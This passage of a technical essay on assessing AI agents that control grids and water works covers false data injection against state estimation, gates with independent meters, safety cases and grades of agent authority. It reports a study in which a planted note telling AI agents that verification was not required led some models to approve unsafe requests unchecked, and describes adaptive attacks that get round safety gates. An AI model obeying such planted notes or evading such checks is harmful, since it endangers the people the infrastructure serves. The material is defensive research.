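where *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the state (here, the flows on the two lines), *H* describes how each reading depends on the state, and *e* is the meters' small errors. Software calculates the estimate *x̂* that best fits all the readings. It then calculates the residual, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, which measures the gap between the actual readings and the ones *x̂* would produce. A residual above a set threshold raises an alarm.

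The table shows what happens when an attacker falsifies the readings in the town's example.

| | True readings | One false meter | Two false meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 60 MW | **30 MW** | **30 MW** |
| Line 2 | 40 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW |
| Total | 100 MW | 100 MW | **70 MW** |
| Estimated flows on lines 1 and 2 | 60 and 40 MW | 40 and 50 MW | 30 and 40 MW |
| Residual | 0 | 17.3 | 0 |

A single false meter raises an alarm because its reading conflicts with the others, but two false meters that agree with each other go undetected, even though the estimate for line 1 is half the true flow.

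Suppose line 1 can safely carry 80 MW, and the agent proposes to open the breaker on line 2 for maintenance, which will shift line 2's power to line 1. The gate adds its figures for the two lines' loads, 30 MW and 40 MW, and releases the command because the total is only 70 MW. Line 1 then carries 100 MW. Rafy's gate would make the same mistake.

### False data that leaves the residual unchanged

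Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this weakness is general. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c* adds *Hc* to the readings. The best-fitting estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the residual becomes

‖(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*)‖ = ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖,

which is the same as before. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is. In the town's example, *c* is −30 MW on line 1 and zero on line 2, so *Hc* lowers the first and third meters by 30 MW. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual.

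In simulations of this attack on a grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually set one chosen part of the estimate to a false value by changing the readings of only ten meters.

In the journal version, which has the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) describe some practical obstacles to the attack. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes often as lines go in and out of service, and has to alter meters in guarded substations or change their readings on the way to the control centre. Experienced staff might also notice the attack. Later research has weakened the first obstacle. According to *Targeted False Data Injection Attack against DC State Estimation without Line Parameters* (2021), the attacker needs to know the layout only of the part of the grid under attack. *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024)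 sets out a version of the attack for the full nonlinear model, so using more realistic equations does not rule it out. Changing readings in transit is easier wherever they cross public networks without encryption, which NERC's staff say is common. Experienced staff cannot stop the agent from acting on false readings if it acts before they look.

The operator can defend the estimate by protecting some of the meters, for example with encryption and locked cabinets. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of "basic" measurements, just enough to determine the whole state, is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. For the town, any two of the three meters are enough. The grid with 1,122 meters has about 300 unknowns, so its operator would have to protect about 300 meters. A gate may need fewer, because it uses only the parts of the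 state that its limits depend on. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, give methods for finding the smallest set of meters that protects a chosen part of the state.

### How many false sensors a proof can allow for

A proof can also allow for some falsified sensors if enough others are accurate. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that an operator can recover the true state of a linear system despite *q* falsified sensors only if every pair of different states would give different readings on more than 2*q* sensors.

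The town's meters fail this test even for one false sensor, because some changes in the flows affect only two meters. The operator can tell that the readings 30, 40 and 100 MW are inconsistent, but not which meter is wrong. Detecting false data is easier than correcting it. *Linear system security* (2017) gives an example with seven sensors in which an attacker has to falsify at least five to escape detection, but only three to prevent the operator from reliably working out the true values.

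A controller can sometimes keep a system safe without knowing its true state. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) described provable safety under sensor attacks as an open problem. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) solved part of this problem with barrier functions in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*. They assume an attacker who knows the whole system, including its defences, and can make up to *s* sensors report anything. Their controller works out every state consistent with the readings and looks for a command that is safe in all of them.

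Suppose the tank has two level sensors, one of which may be giving false readings, and they read 4.90 m and 1.00 m. Running the pump could overfill the tank if the first is right, and leaving it off could let the tank run dry if the second is right, so no command is certain to be safe. A third sensor would show which reading is false, because the two accurate sensors would agree. Tan and colleagues give more general conditions for when a safe command exists. Roughly, more than half the sensors must be accurate, and if any 2*s* sensors are removed, the rest must still determine the quantities that the safety limits depend on.

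The proof covers linear systems without measurement noise, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't change which sensors are attacked. The hardest assumption for an operator to justify is *s*, the maximum number of compromised sensors. If three sensors report through one network switch, an intruder who controls that switch can falsify all three readings. The same common-cause problem also defeats protection layers. The operator has to support "at most one of three" with wiring diagrams and access rights, because the proof assumes that limit.

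### A gate with its own meters

Gates and checkers for grid agents have generally treated measurements as correct. For example, *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) presents a learned verifier that compares the agents' forecasts, estimates and commands with measurements and a simplified grid model. In simulation, the verifier kept every voltage within limits on the test days. But it missed most messages that repeated old but coherent data, and attacks on the measurements themselves were outside its scope.

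Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested gates against false measurements. The study simulates a feeder, which is a local distribution network, with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage nearby, so the operator caps how much each installation may export. An agent or anyone else can ask to raise the caps. A request is unsafe if it would push the voltage above 105% of its nominal value anywhere on the feeder. Xia generated 1,654 cases, all close to the limit, and kept the simulated grid separate from the operator's model of it. A gate could therefore approve a request that was safe in the operator's model but unsafe on the simulated grid. Rafy's main test could not have revealed this error.

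Much of the operator's data comes from the solar installations, through their vendors' cloud services. Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors. In the main attack, the attacker controls all the solar data and knows the operator's model and measurements, but can't alter the utility's own sensors or customers' smart meters. Few other meters on such a feeder would contradict false solar data. In a typical attack, one of the standard test statistics rose by 0.9, but it would have needed to rise by about 30 to trigger an alarm.

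The ordinary gate adds the rise expected from the request to the estimated voltage, and approves the request if the result is within the limit and the readings pass the residual tests. Xia's independent gate also reads smart meters at the four points where it expects the largest rise, and adds the expected rise to each reading. Suppose false data has lowered an estimate to 102.8%, the smart meter reads 103.5%, and the expected rise is 2 percentage points. The ordinary gate calculates 104.8% and approves the request, while the independent gate calculates 105.5% and refuses it. The full version also applies a quarter or half of the change as a trial, and compares the change in the meter readings with the model's prediction.

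| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the agent's data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar installations for their voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Compares four smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates the voltage from four smart meters | 3.2% | 21% |
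| The same, with a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Wider margins worked badly because an attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside it. The 1% margin rejected every safe request because Xia had placed all of them within 1% of the limit, so this result overstates how often the margin would reject safe requests in everyday operation. The independent gate's 22% rejection rate for safe requests is overstated for the same reason. Its smart-meter check rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away.

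How the gate used the meters mattered as much as which meters it used. Comparing the meter readings with the estimate caught less than half of the unsafe requests, because the attacker needs to shift only a few voltages, by amounts within a meter's ordinary error. Feeding the readings into the state estimator also worked poorly. When both designs were tuned to reject similar shares of safe requests, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct recalculation approved 8%. The estimator combined four correct readings with many false ones, so the correct readings moved the estimate only about a sixth of the way back to the true values. Giving the solar data much less weight cut the 32% to about 10%, but this requires the operator to decide in advance which source to distrust.

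With one smart-meter reading, the gate approved 19% of unsafe requests, and with sixteen it approved only 0.2%. But the share of safe requests it rejected rose from 11% to 37%, because each extra meter is another chance for a small error to cross the limit.

The 3.1% figure comes from 147 unsafe requests, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 7%. The 3.1% figure also depends on the attacker being unable to reach the smart meters. When the gate made the same recalculation with voltages from the compromised solar channel, it approved 82% of unsafe requests.

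### Attacks designed for the independent gate

Xia also proved that at each point the independent gate checks, the voltage can exceed its limit by no more than the smart meter's error plus the model's error in predicting the voltage rise. This holds whatever the attacker does to the estimated voltage.

Xia then let the attacker adapt to the gate, and 87% of unsafe requests got through. The bound was correct, but the attacker had made the prediction error large. The gate took the current voltage from smart meters but calculated the expected rise from the output that the solar installations reported, so false reports could make the rise look much smaller than it would be. The trial step didn't expose this, because the response to a partial change still looked normal.

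The repaired gate calculated the rise from the export caps the operator had set, which the attacker couldn't alter. This had almost no downside in normal operation. The best attack then got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for the same attacker against the estimator with smart-meter readings. Most of the violations the repaired gate missed were small. It approved 1.7% of requests that would exceed the limit by more than 0.5%.

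A 20% success rate is still too high to rely on the check alone, because a persistent adversary would need only about five attempts on average if the attempts were independent. In practice, a refused request goes to a human operator, who may start to ask questions. Xia, the designer, underestimated the weakness that remained after the repair, predicting that at least 90% of the adapted attacks would change the expected rise by 0.2% or less, but only 71% did.

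### Errors in the operator's records

A gate's model can be wrong without an attacker. Distribution lines usually have three live conductors, called phases, and a small solar installation connects to one of them. Utilities often have the wrong phase on file. The gate then adds the installation's power to the wrong conductor and misses the voltage rise on the right one. Xia tested this error and several others:

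| Error in the operator's records | Unsafe requests approved with shared data | Approved by the independent gate with a trial step |
|---|---|---|
| Solar installation listed on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Line's impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| Voltage regulator's position one step off | 14% | 1% |
| Inverter's voltage control off but listed as on | 12% | 3% |

These rates are lower than those under attack, but independent meters helped less because a smart meter's phase label comes from the same records. When the label is wrong, the gate misreads the meter too. The trial step helps because it tests the model's response directly. It missed some errors because a quarter of the requested change often moved the voltage too little to distinguish from meter noise.

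The ordinary residual tests caught the largest mistakes. When the recorded switch position was wrong, the gate that uses the same data as the agent rejected every request, safe or unsafe, and would have kept rejecting safe ones until someone corrected the record. The overstated line ratings that Rafy tested are the same kind of error.

The assessor should ask when staff last compared the relevant records with the equipment in the field and how many errors they found, because better cybersecurity can't correct inaccurate records. If staff checked 300 randomly chosen records and found no errors, that would support a claim that fewer than 1% of the records are wrong.

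### Agents that checked for themselves

If the agent can also read independent meters, it might catch false data without a gate. Xia tried this with three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The models decided whether to approve each request, and had tools to run the state estimator, predict a request's effect, read smart meters and make a trial step.

Xia had expected the agents to fail in the same way as the ordinary gate, but they did much better. They read smart meters in 89% to 100% of episodes without being told to. Under false data, none of the 174 unsafe requests ended in a violation, while a simple program that relied on the estimate allowed all of them. But the agents were cautious. On safe requests without an attack, they released only 68% to 76% of the solar power requested, compared with 96% for the simple program backed by the independent gate.

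When Xia added a note to the data saying that verification was not required, Haiku approved two of the 29 unsafe requests under attack without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them where the model predicted the largest rise. Opus was unaffected. Written instructions to verify did not clearly help. Under wrong phase labels, violations among the 23 unsafe requests fell from 4 to 1 for Haiku but rose from 1 to 4 for Sonnet and from 0 to 2 for Opus, and chance could explain the differences. Checking the agents' decisions with the independent gate removed every violation that the note had caused.

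In another experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent gate as a tool. In one version they could choose whether to use it, and in the other the grid accepted only approvals the gate had verified. Xia compared the models with two simple programs, one of which never used the gate.

| | Episodes that used the gate when it was optional | Violations when optional | Violations when required |
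|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 of 164 unsafe requests | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Program that never used the gate | 0% | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Requiring the agents to use the gate didn't reduce their violations, because they were already using it. All but one of the violations came from requests the gate had wrongly approved, nearly always because of a wrong phase label. The other came from the gate's own trial step, which pushed the voltage 0.01% over the limit.

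The requirement still serves a purpose despite these results. It prevented all 72 violations by the program that never checked, though it also blocked that program's safe requests. For the agents, it reduced the solar power released by 2 to 5 percentage points. An operator can't know in advance whether the next model, or the same model after a cleverer note, will keep checking.

The study's limits matter for any real plant. It covers one simulated feeder in steady conditions, so it doesn't test fast changes or communication delays. On-demand smart-meter readings, which take minutes in practice, arrive instantly in the simulation. The adaptive attacker chose from 18 candidate attacks for each case, and a more thorough search might find a more effective one. The attackers in the agent trials didn't adapt to the agents' checks. All the agents came from one family of models and used tools that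 Xia designed. The difference between 95% and 3.1% is large enough to guide design, but neither figure is an estimate for another network.

### Other ways to get independent evidence

Smart meters can be used to check a voltage limit on a feeder. In other cases, the operator may have to add a source of evidence or test the existing ones.

A hard-wired sensor connects directly to the gate or the equipment, bypassing the plant's network. At the tank, a float switch at 4.90 m could cut the pump's power whatever the level sensor reports. Nobody can falsify a hard-wired sensor's signal remotely, though someone with access to the site can still tamper with it. The sensor needs cable, installation and regular tests by a technician, since a stuck float looks the same on a screen as a working one. Each sensor also covers only one point, so this approach is practical for a tank but much less so for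 hundreds of places on a feeder.

Physical watermarking tests whether readings respond to the real process. The operator adds small, secret, random changes to the commands and checks that their effects appear in the measurements. For example, the tank's gate could stop the pump for five minutes at unpredictable times. If an attacker were replaying yesterday's readings, the level would appear to keep rising. The method is designed to catch replayed data, which passes a residual test because it is consistent. But an attacker who can tell when the pump stops can calculate the right response and falsify that too. Watermarking also continually disturbs the process, in this case through extra pump starts and less precise control.

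Staged release, such as Xia's trial step, applies part of a command and continues only if the process responds as predicted. It is good at finding errors in the model, but on its own it barely helped against false solar data, and 94% of unsafe requests were still approved. It takes time, and the trial itself can do harm. When the agents made their own trial steps, voltage briefly exceeded the limit in 7 of 1,027 episodes. Staged release also works only for commands the operator can divide, such as changing a pump's speed, and not for opening or closing a breaker.

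### Tracing each input to its source

For each safety claim, the assessor should list every input the gate uses and ask where each one comes from, who could falsify it or get it wrong, and which other source would reveal the error. At the water works, the claim is that no water above pH 11 will leave the site. The gate calculates the dose from the flow, the dosing pump's rate and the strength of the caustic soda.

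| Input | Source | How it could be false | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through the works | Meter on the control network | An intruder changes the reading | A second meter, wired to the gate |
| Dosing pump's rate | The pump's own controller | The pump runs faster than its controller reports | The falling weight of the chemical tank |
| Strength of the caustic soda | Supplier's delivery note | The supplier delivers a solution twice as strong | A test of each delivery by staff |
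| The gate's limits and model | Configuration file | A remote update changes them | A signed copy that the vendor can't alter |

The delivery note is easy to overlook because it isn't a measurement. If the agent and the gate both read it, an attacker could mislead both with one forged note.

The list has to include the inputs to every prediction as well as the current readings. Xia's first independent gate failed because one of those inputs still came from the attacker's channel. The gate, rather than the agent, should also choose which meters to check, using information the attacker can't change. When Xia's gate picked its four meters by their estimated voltage, the attacker could steer it away from the dangerous points, and unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%.

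Each claim should have at least one source that neither the agent nor the attacker named in the claim can reach. The best such source measures the harmful condition itself. At the water works, this is a pH sensor at the outlet, wired directly to the gate. The sensor detects a bad dose only after the chemical is in the water, so the works also needs a holding tank or enough pipe to leave time to stop the flow before the water reaches customers.

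Whether a source counts as independent depends on the threat. If the only problem is a wrong record, rereading the voltages from the solar installations is nearly as informative as reading smart meters, but it is worthless if an attacker controls the installations' data. The operator should therefore fill in the table separately for mistakes and for attacks.

Testers can then check the table on a copy of the system. They falsify one source at a time, including all data that passes through it, and submit commands that are unsafe in the simulated plant. If the gate releases any of these commands, the safety claim depends on that source alone, and the operator has to protect the source or add another.

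## Matching the evidence to the authority the agent is given

By now an assessor may have a measured detection rate, a red-team report, a proof and a list of the inputs the proof relies on. The value of this evidence depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A filter that catches 99% of errors could be ample for an agent that drafts maintenance advice, but nearly useless for one that doses drinking water while under attack.

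Dai and colleagues use the term "autonomy paradox" for the idea that the more freedom an operator gives a generative model, the more fixed structure the system around it needs. The five grades below turn that idea into requirements. They combine the rules, tests and proofs discussed so far, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them.

### Five grades of authority

| Authority | Claim to show | Least evidence | Evidence that does not suffice | Reason |
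|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | The agent cannot change the process or open a route into the control network | An account without write permission; a one-way data path; testers who tried to write from the agent's server and failed | A prompt that forbids writing; a product sheet that calls it an "assistant" | Access rights hold when someone deceives the agent, and instructions may not |
| Advise a person who acts | Operators with the advice make no more dangerous errors than operators without it | Error rates on this plant's own cases, including upsets; a trial with planted bad advice and an independent display | Average accuracy; months without an accident | The operator is the barrier, so the test has to include the operator |
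| Act within fixed limits | No sequence of the agent's commands can take the process out of its safe set | A proof for a gate or a physical limit; a test of each assumption, including attempts at bypass; a measurement the attacker cannot reach | A detection rate, however high; a gate tested only against its own model | A persistent adversary will find what a filter misses |
| Change set points or control logic more widely | Every setting the agent can install keeps the process stable and within limits | The same evidence for the whole range of settings; an engineer's check of each new version of the logic; a tested fallback controller | A better score in simulation; a proof about single commands | New logic changes the system that the proof describes |
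| Alter or bypass protection | Protection works as well after the change as before | None exists today for a learned model, so the assessor should refuse and leave the change to qualified staff | A clean record; a proof that relies on the same protection | Direct action is tolerable only if protection still works when the agent fails |

The grade applies to each command rather than to the agent as a whole, because one agent might read every sensor at a water works, change a tank's target level within limits and only advise on dosing. An agent's authority is determined by the commands the equipment accepts from its account. InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026) reports a warning from the cyber agencies of five countries that agents in critical infrastructure often have access rights that organisations cannot safely monitor. Testers should therefore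 try sending write commands from a "read-only" account instead of asking the vendor whether the account allows them.

The table applies when the worst credible result is serious. If that result is minor and staff can undo it in time, as with an agent that runs the fountains in a park, measured rates can be enough to let the agent act directly.

Two agents at the same grade can still differ in how much authority they have. Dai and colleagues describe autonomy along six dimensions, including how fast the agent acts, how people can override it and how much one action constrains later ones. An agent that changes a dose every minute has more authority than one that changes it daily, so the permit should state how often the agent may act.

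*Narrow and Deep* (2026) gives a good example of fixed limits in an air-handling system for industrial dry rooms. Every set-point change by the agent goes through one piece of code, which checks whether the set point is on an allowed list, whether the value is within range, and whether a person has written to the plant recently. The code also caps each step and the total change, both per hour and overall, and makes the agent wait before its next change. After sending a new value, the code checks that the plant has taken it. It logs both accepted and refused commands. These checks keep the agent within its limits, but showing that the limits are safe requires a model of the process.

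In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language model proposes when and how much to drain tanks at a water treatment plant. The prompt lists the permitted actuators and the prohibited actions. The system also forces the model's output into a fixed format and evaluates each strategy before choosing one. An assessor could count the fixed format and the evaluation step as partial safeguards after testing them, but should not count the prompt as a safeguard.

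*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) cites a laboratory system for trapped ions in which a language model writes the control code. In a test, automatic checks approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts. By the rule of three, the false-rejection rate is probably below 0.5%, but the result doesn't show whether the checks would stop dangerous scripts. The paper's own safety layer, for a coating machine, has no model of the coating process, and nobody has deliberately tried to break it.

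Few published grid agents come close to meeting the requirements for direct action. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares several by whether they explicitly check each result and fail safely. Its own system does both. Among the others, the paper rates the check as partial in one and implicit in another, and finds no check in a third.

Wider changes are harder to assess because a controller can improve on average and still become more dangerous. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), which uses language-model agents to tune the standard controllers in chemical plants, warns that a better score does not ensure a safe controller. A retuned controller might reach its target temperature sooner in every simulation, then overshoot the temperature limit when a valve sticks.

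An agent that acts directly also needs a fallback for when it has no acceptable command. *From Detection to Action* (2026) checks an agent's recovery plan for a process plant against interlocks and operating limits, and switches to a safety fallback if no plan passes. For city drains, *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) reverts to a validated control strategy when the agent's action fails its checks. In both designs, the fallback needs its own evidence because it will run when conditions are unusual.

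### Putting proof and measurement into one safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), formal safety cases began in Britain and have spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and their owners maintain them until the system is retired.

For an AI agent, the case should use a proof for any physical harm that engineers can express in numbers, such as a tank level or a dose. Measured rates are the right evidence for things nobody can fully specify, such as whether the agent has understood a work order or how often operators catch its errors. The case also has to connect the proof to the plant by testing the proof's assumptions. For the water tank, a short version might look like this:

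- Claim: Commands from the agent cannot raise the tank above 5 m.
  - Argument: The gate keeps the level at or below 5 m as long as its assumptions hold.
    - The gate's rule is correct. Evidence: a proof that an independent engineer has checked.
    - The installed program follows the rule. Evidence: verified code, and a check that the plant runs that version.
    - Every pump command passes through the gate. Evidence: testers with the agent's passwords could not start the pump by any other route.
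    - The level sensor is accurate to within 0.05 m. Evidence: calibration records, and a separately wired float switch.
    - The pump stops on command. Evidence: 300 test stops without a failure.
    - 5 m is the right limit. Evidence: a survey of the rim and the overflow pipe.
- Claim: The agent keeps the town supplied without wearing out the pump.
  - Argument: It performs at least as well as the present controller.
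    - Evidence: shortages, pump starts and operator corrections, measured over six months of side-by-side running.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that assert safety outright from claims that hold only under stated constraints. The claim about the tank's level is of the second kind, which an assessor should welcome because a tester can check each constraint.

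With a correct proof, the remaining risk is that an assumption is false. Bensalem and colleagues combine the guarantees of several layers with a bound that works for assumptions too:

P(harm) ≤ P(*A*₁ false) + P(*A*₂ false) + … + P(*A*ₙ false).

Suppose the agent asks to pump into a full tank. There is at most a 0.5% chance that the sensor reads too low, 1% that the pump fails to stop, 0.5% that a command has bypassed the gate and 0.5% that the gate is running the wrong program. If the proof's other assumptions hold, the probability that the tank overflows is at most 2.5%, even if these failures are related. The probabilities add because any one of these failures could cause an overflow, whereas independent protection layers must all fail, so their probabilities multiply. A more elegant proof would not lower the 2.5%, but a second relay could remove most of the 1% chance that the pump fails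 to stop.

The sum works for mistakes and breakdowns. Nobody can supply the probabilities for a deliberate attack, so the assessor has to check whether the attacker named in the claim could make each assumption false.

Safety cases tend to go wrong in a few familiar ways:

- The top claim is wider than the evidence. A proof about single commands ends up under the heading "The agent is safe".
- The case counts the same safeguard twice. Staff measure two unsafe commands a year with the filter switched on, then multiply by the filter's failure rate again.
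- An assumption has no owner. The proof needs an accurate flow meter, but nobody is responsible for calibrating it.
- Tests of the parts stand in for a test of the whole. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers and concluded that evidence about an agent has to cover whole sequences of decisions, because failures often arise between the planner, the memory and the tools.
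- The authors start from the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who had prepared its safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, after decades of flying.

### Assessment one: releasing solar power

The figures in this assessment and the next are invented unless credited to a source. A distribution feeder has 20 solar installations with a total capacity of 6 MW. On sunny days the operator caps their exports to keep the voltage at or below 105% of its nominal value. Staff are busy and lift the caps late, which wastes about 900 MWh a year. The utility wants an agent to lift the caps instead, about 1,000 times a year. It expects to recover 600 of the 900 MWh, worth $24,000 at $40 per MWh.

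The worst credible result is a voltage high enough to damage customers' appliances, which the utility puts at 106% of nominal. The utility claims that the agent's commands will not take the feeder above that level, even if an attacker controls all the solar data and every document the agent reads. It also claims that, in ordinary operation, the commands will take the feeder above 105% no more than five times a year.

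| Evidence submitted | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decided correctly on 4,960 of 5,000 past requests | Accepted for usefulness, refused for safety | Only 45 of the requests were unsafe, and nobody had falsified the data |
| A learned filter blocked 97% of known prompt injections | Refused | The attacks were fixed in advance, and false solar readings contain no suspicious text |
| A proof limits how far the voltage at each metered point can exceed the gate's limit | Accepted with conditions | It holds whatever the agent proposes |
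| Outside testers adapted their attacks to the gate and got 36 of 200 unsafe requests through, none above 105.7% | Accepted | The test measures how often the gate fails and agrees with the proof on how badly |
| The utility's records show the phase of each installation and meter | Refused | Nobody has compared them with the equipment |

The proof is the kind Xia developed. It covers a gate that recalculates the voltage from independent smart meters and approves a release if the result is at most 105%. If a meter can be wrong by up to 0.5 percentage points and the predicted rise by up to 0.3, the true voltage is at most 105 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 105.8%. That meets the 106% claim, but only at points with a meter, so the assessor requires one wherever a release could bring the voltage near the limit. The gate must also calculate the rise from the export caps rather than the solar installations' own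 reports, because Xia's attacker exploited reliance on those reports.

Wrong phase labels would also invalidate the proof. There are only 20 installations, so a crew can check all their labels, and those of the meters the gate uses, in a few days. The assessor therefore asks for a full check instead of a sample.

The assessor also finds a gap that neither the proof nor the tests covered. Suppose the highest meter reads 102.9% under a cloud and a release adds 1.4 points. The gate calculates 104.3% and approves. Ten minutes later the sun comes out, installations already permitted to export more do so, and the voltage rises another 0.9 points to 105.2%. Xia's study used steady conditions, so it couldn't have revealed this. The gate therefore has to include the rise that full sun and low demand could cause before its next check, and the 0.3-point error also has to cover that forecast.

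Under that rule, the gate can allow a rise of only 1.2 points, so it could either refuse the request or trim it to about six-sevenths of its size. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) uses such a gate on a simulated feeder. When a request would break a voltage or line limit, the gate searches for the smallest cut that makes it acceptable. The paper's guarantee of no violations depends on an accurate model of the feeder, and the same guarantee here would too.

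The assessor can accept an 18% success rate for adapted attacks if staff respond to refusals, because the proof limits the harm. Without that limit, the rate would be alarming. Each refusal suspends the agent until an operator investigates, so an attacker has an 18% chance of getting a request through before the first refusal. If operators mistake half of the refused attacks for routine errors and restart the agent, the chance rises to 31%. In either case, the voltage stays below 106%.

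This rule is practical because the gate rarely rejects safe requests except near the limit. If 100 safe requests a year fall within 1% of the limit and the gate rejects 22% of them, as in Xia's tests, operators have to look into about two false rejections a month. More accurate meters would reduce that number. When Xia cut the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1%, false rejections fell from 36% to 9% in a version of the gate without the trial step.

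The assessor decides that the agent may act within fixed limits once the utility has checked the labels, added the missing meters and changed the gate's calculation. The agent may raise caps by at most 500 kW at a time, no more than once every 15 minutes, and the old caps return if the meters stop responding. The gate must also keep a log like Rafy's, in which each entry includes a digest of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The assessor refuses the vendor's request for permission to change the installations' voltage-control settings, because the gate's predictions depend on them.

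### Assessment two: dosing caustic soda

The water works normally adds 2 grams of caustic soda per second to a flow of 100 litres per second, or 20 milligrams per litre. For 18 months an agent has proposed changes to the dose and a person has approved each one. Approving 18,000 proposals a year at two minutes each takes 600 hours, and the utility wants to stop requiring approval for routine changes. The utility makes the two claims set out earlier for the works: the agent's commands will cause water above pH 11 to leave the works no more than once in 100,000 years, and a skilled attacker (security level 3) who keeps trying cannot use the agent to cause such a release.

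Recent events make such an attacker plausible. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes a report by the security firm Dragos on intruders who attacked Mexican government bodies in 2025 and 2026, including the water utility that serves the Monterrey region. The intruders used commercial AI models to write tools and look for a route from the office network to the control system. One model on its own identified an industrial gateway as a promising target. The attempt failed, and Dragos found that AI had sped up known methods without adding new ones. The assessor therefore assumes an attacker who is already in the office network and can edit any work order.

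| Evidence submitted | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000 proposals in 18 months without an accident | Accepted for usefulness, refused for safety | Only about three proposals were unsafe, and a person reviewed each one |
| A learned filter catches 99% of unsafe commands | Refused against attack; limited credit against mistakes | It runs on the control server and shares one factor of ten with everything else there |
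| Red-team attacks succeeded 31 times in 20,000 attempts, always by fixing the pump's rate and then cutting the flow | Accepted | It shows which hazard the other safeguards must remove |
| A proof that a software gate keeps the calculated dose at or below 40 mg per litre | Logic accepted, credit refused | The gate runs on the agent's server and reads the same flow meter |
| A safety system with a failure probability of 0.005 stops the pump if water at the outlet is too alkaline | Accepted for mistakes, refused against attack | The workstation that programs it is on the control network |
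| The prompt forbids the agent to fix the pump's rate | Refused | A planted instruction could override it |

Moving the gate to separate hardware and building it to the safety standard would cost the utility $80,000. The assessor suggests a cheaper physical limit. The utility restricts the dosing pump mechanically to 2.5 grams per second and installs a flow switch that cuts the pump's power whenever the flow drops below 70 litres per second. The dose can then never exceed

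2.5 ÷ 70 = 0.036 grams per litre, or 36 mg per litre.

This is a proof of safety in one line, and it contains no software. An attacker who controls the agent, the filter and every document still cannot raise the dose above that limit. Most of the work goes into the assumptions:

- Laboratory tests on the works' own water show that 40 mg per litre keeps it below pH 11. River water changes, so staff must repeat the tests each season.
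- A delivery of caustic soda at twice the expected strength would raise the limit to 71 mg per litre. Staff must test each delivery before they unload it.
- The switch could be 5% out, which would allow 38 mg per litre. That is still acceptable.
- The switch could fail. The supplier has to show 300 trips without a failure on a test bench, which supports a failure probability of 0.01, and technicians have to test the installed switch every month.
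- The switch and the safety system both cut the pump's power. They need separate relays, or one stuck relay would defeat both.

For mistakes, the expected rate is the two unsafe commands a year multiplied by the chances that the control system, the switch and the safety system each fail to stop one. That gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years, which exactly meets the target. For attacks, the argument relies on the switch and the pump's mechanical limit, which nobody can alter remotely. The assessor still requires the utility to take the safety system's workstation off the control network, because the works relies on that system for hazards other than the agent.

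The physical limit also stops dosing when staff wash a filter and the flow drops to 5 litres per second, so a little acidic water reaches the storage tank. The works can tolerate that for an hour, but over weeks too little caustic soda could let the water dissolve lead from old pipes. Neither of the utility's claims covers that harm. The assessor therefore adds a lower limit on the target dose and has staff confirm any low setting that lasts more than a day.

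Until the utility has met these conditions, the agent can only advise. Afterwards it may set the target dose between 15 and 25 mg per litre, changing it by at most 1 mg per litre an hour. Moving from the usual 20 to the maximum therefore takes about five hours, and staff, who sample the water every two hours, would have a chance to notice. The agent may no longer set a fixed rate for the pump. The assessor also refuses outright the vendor's request to let the agent switch off the outlet's pH sensor when it needs cleaning, because that would bypass protection.

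### What critics of these decisions would say

Some engineers would not have let either agent act. Dai and colleagues quote the engineer Missy Cummings, who considers generative AI "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". The nine agencies led by CISA take the milder position that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions. They hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety, but their list of possible uses of AI includes small predictive models that maintain a known safe state.

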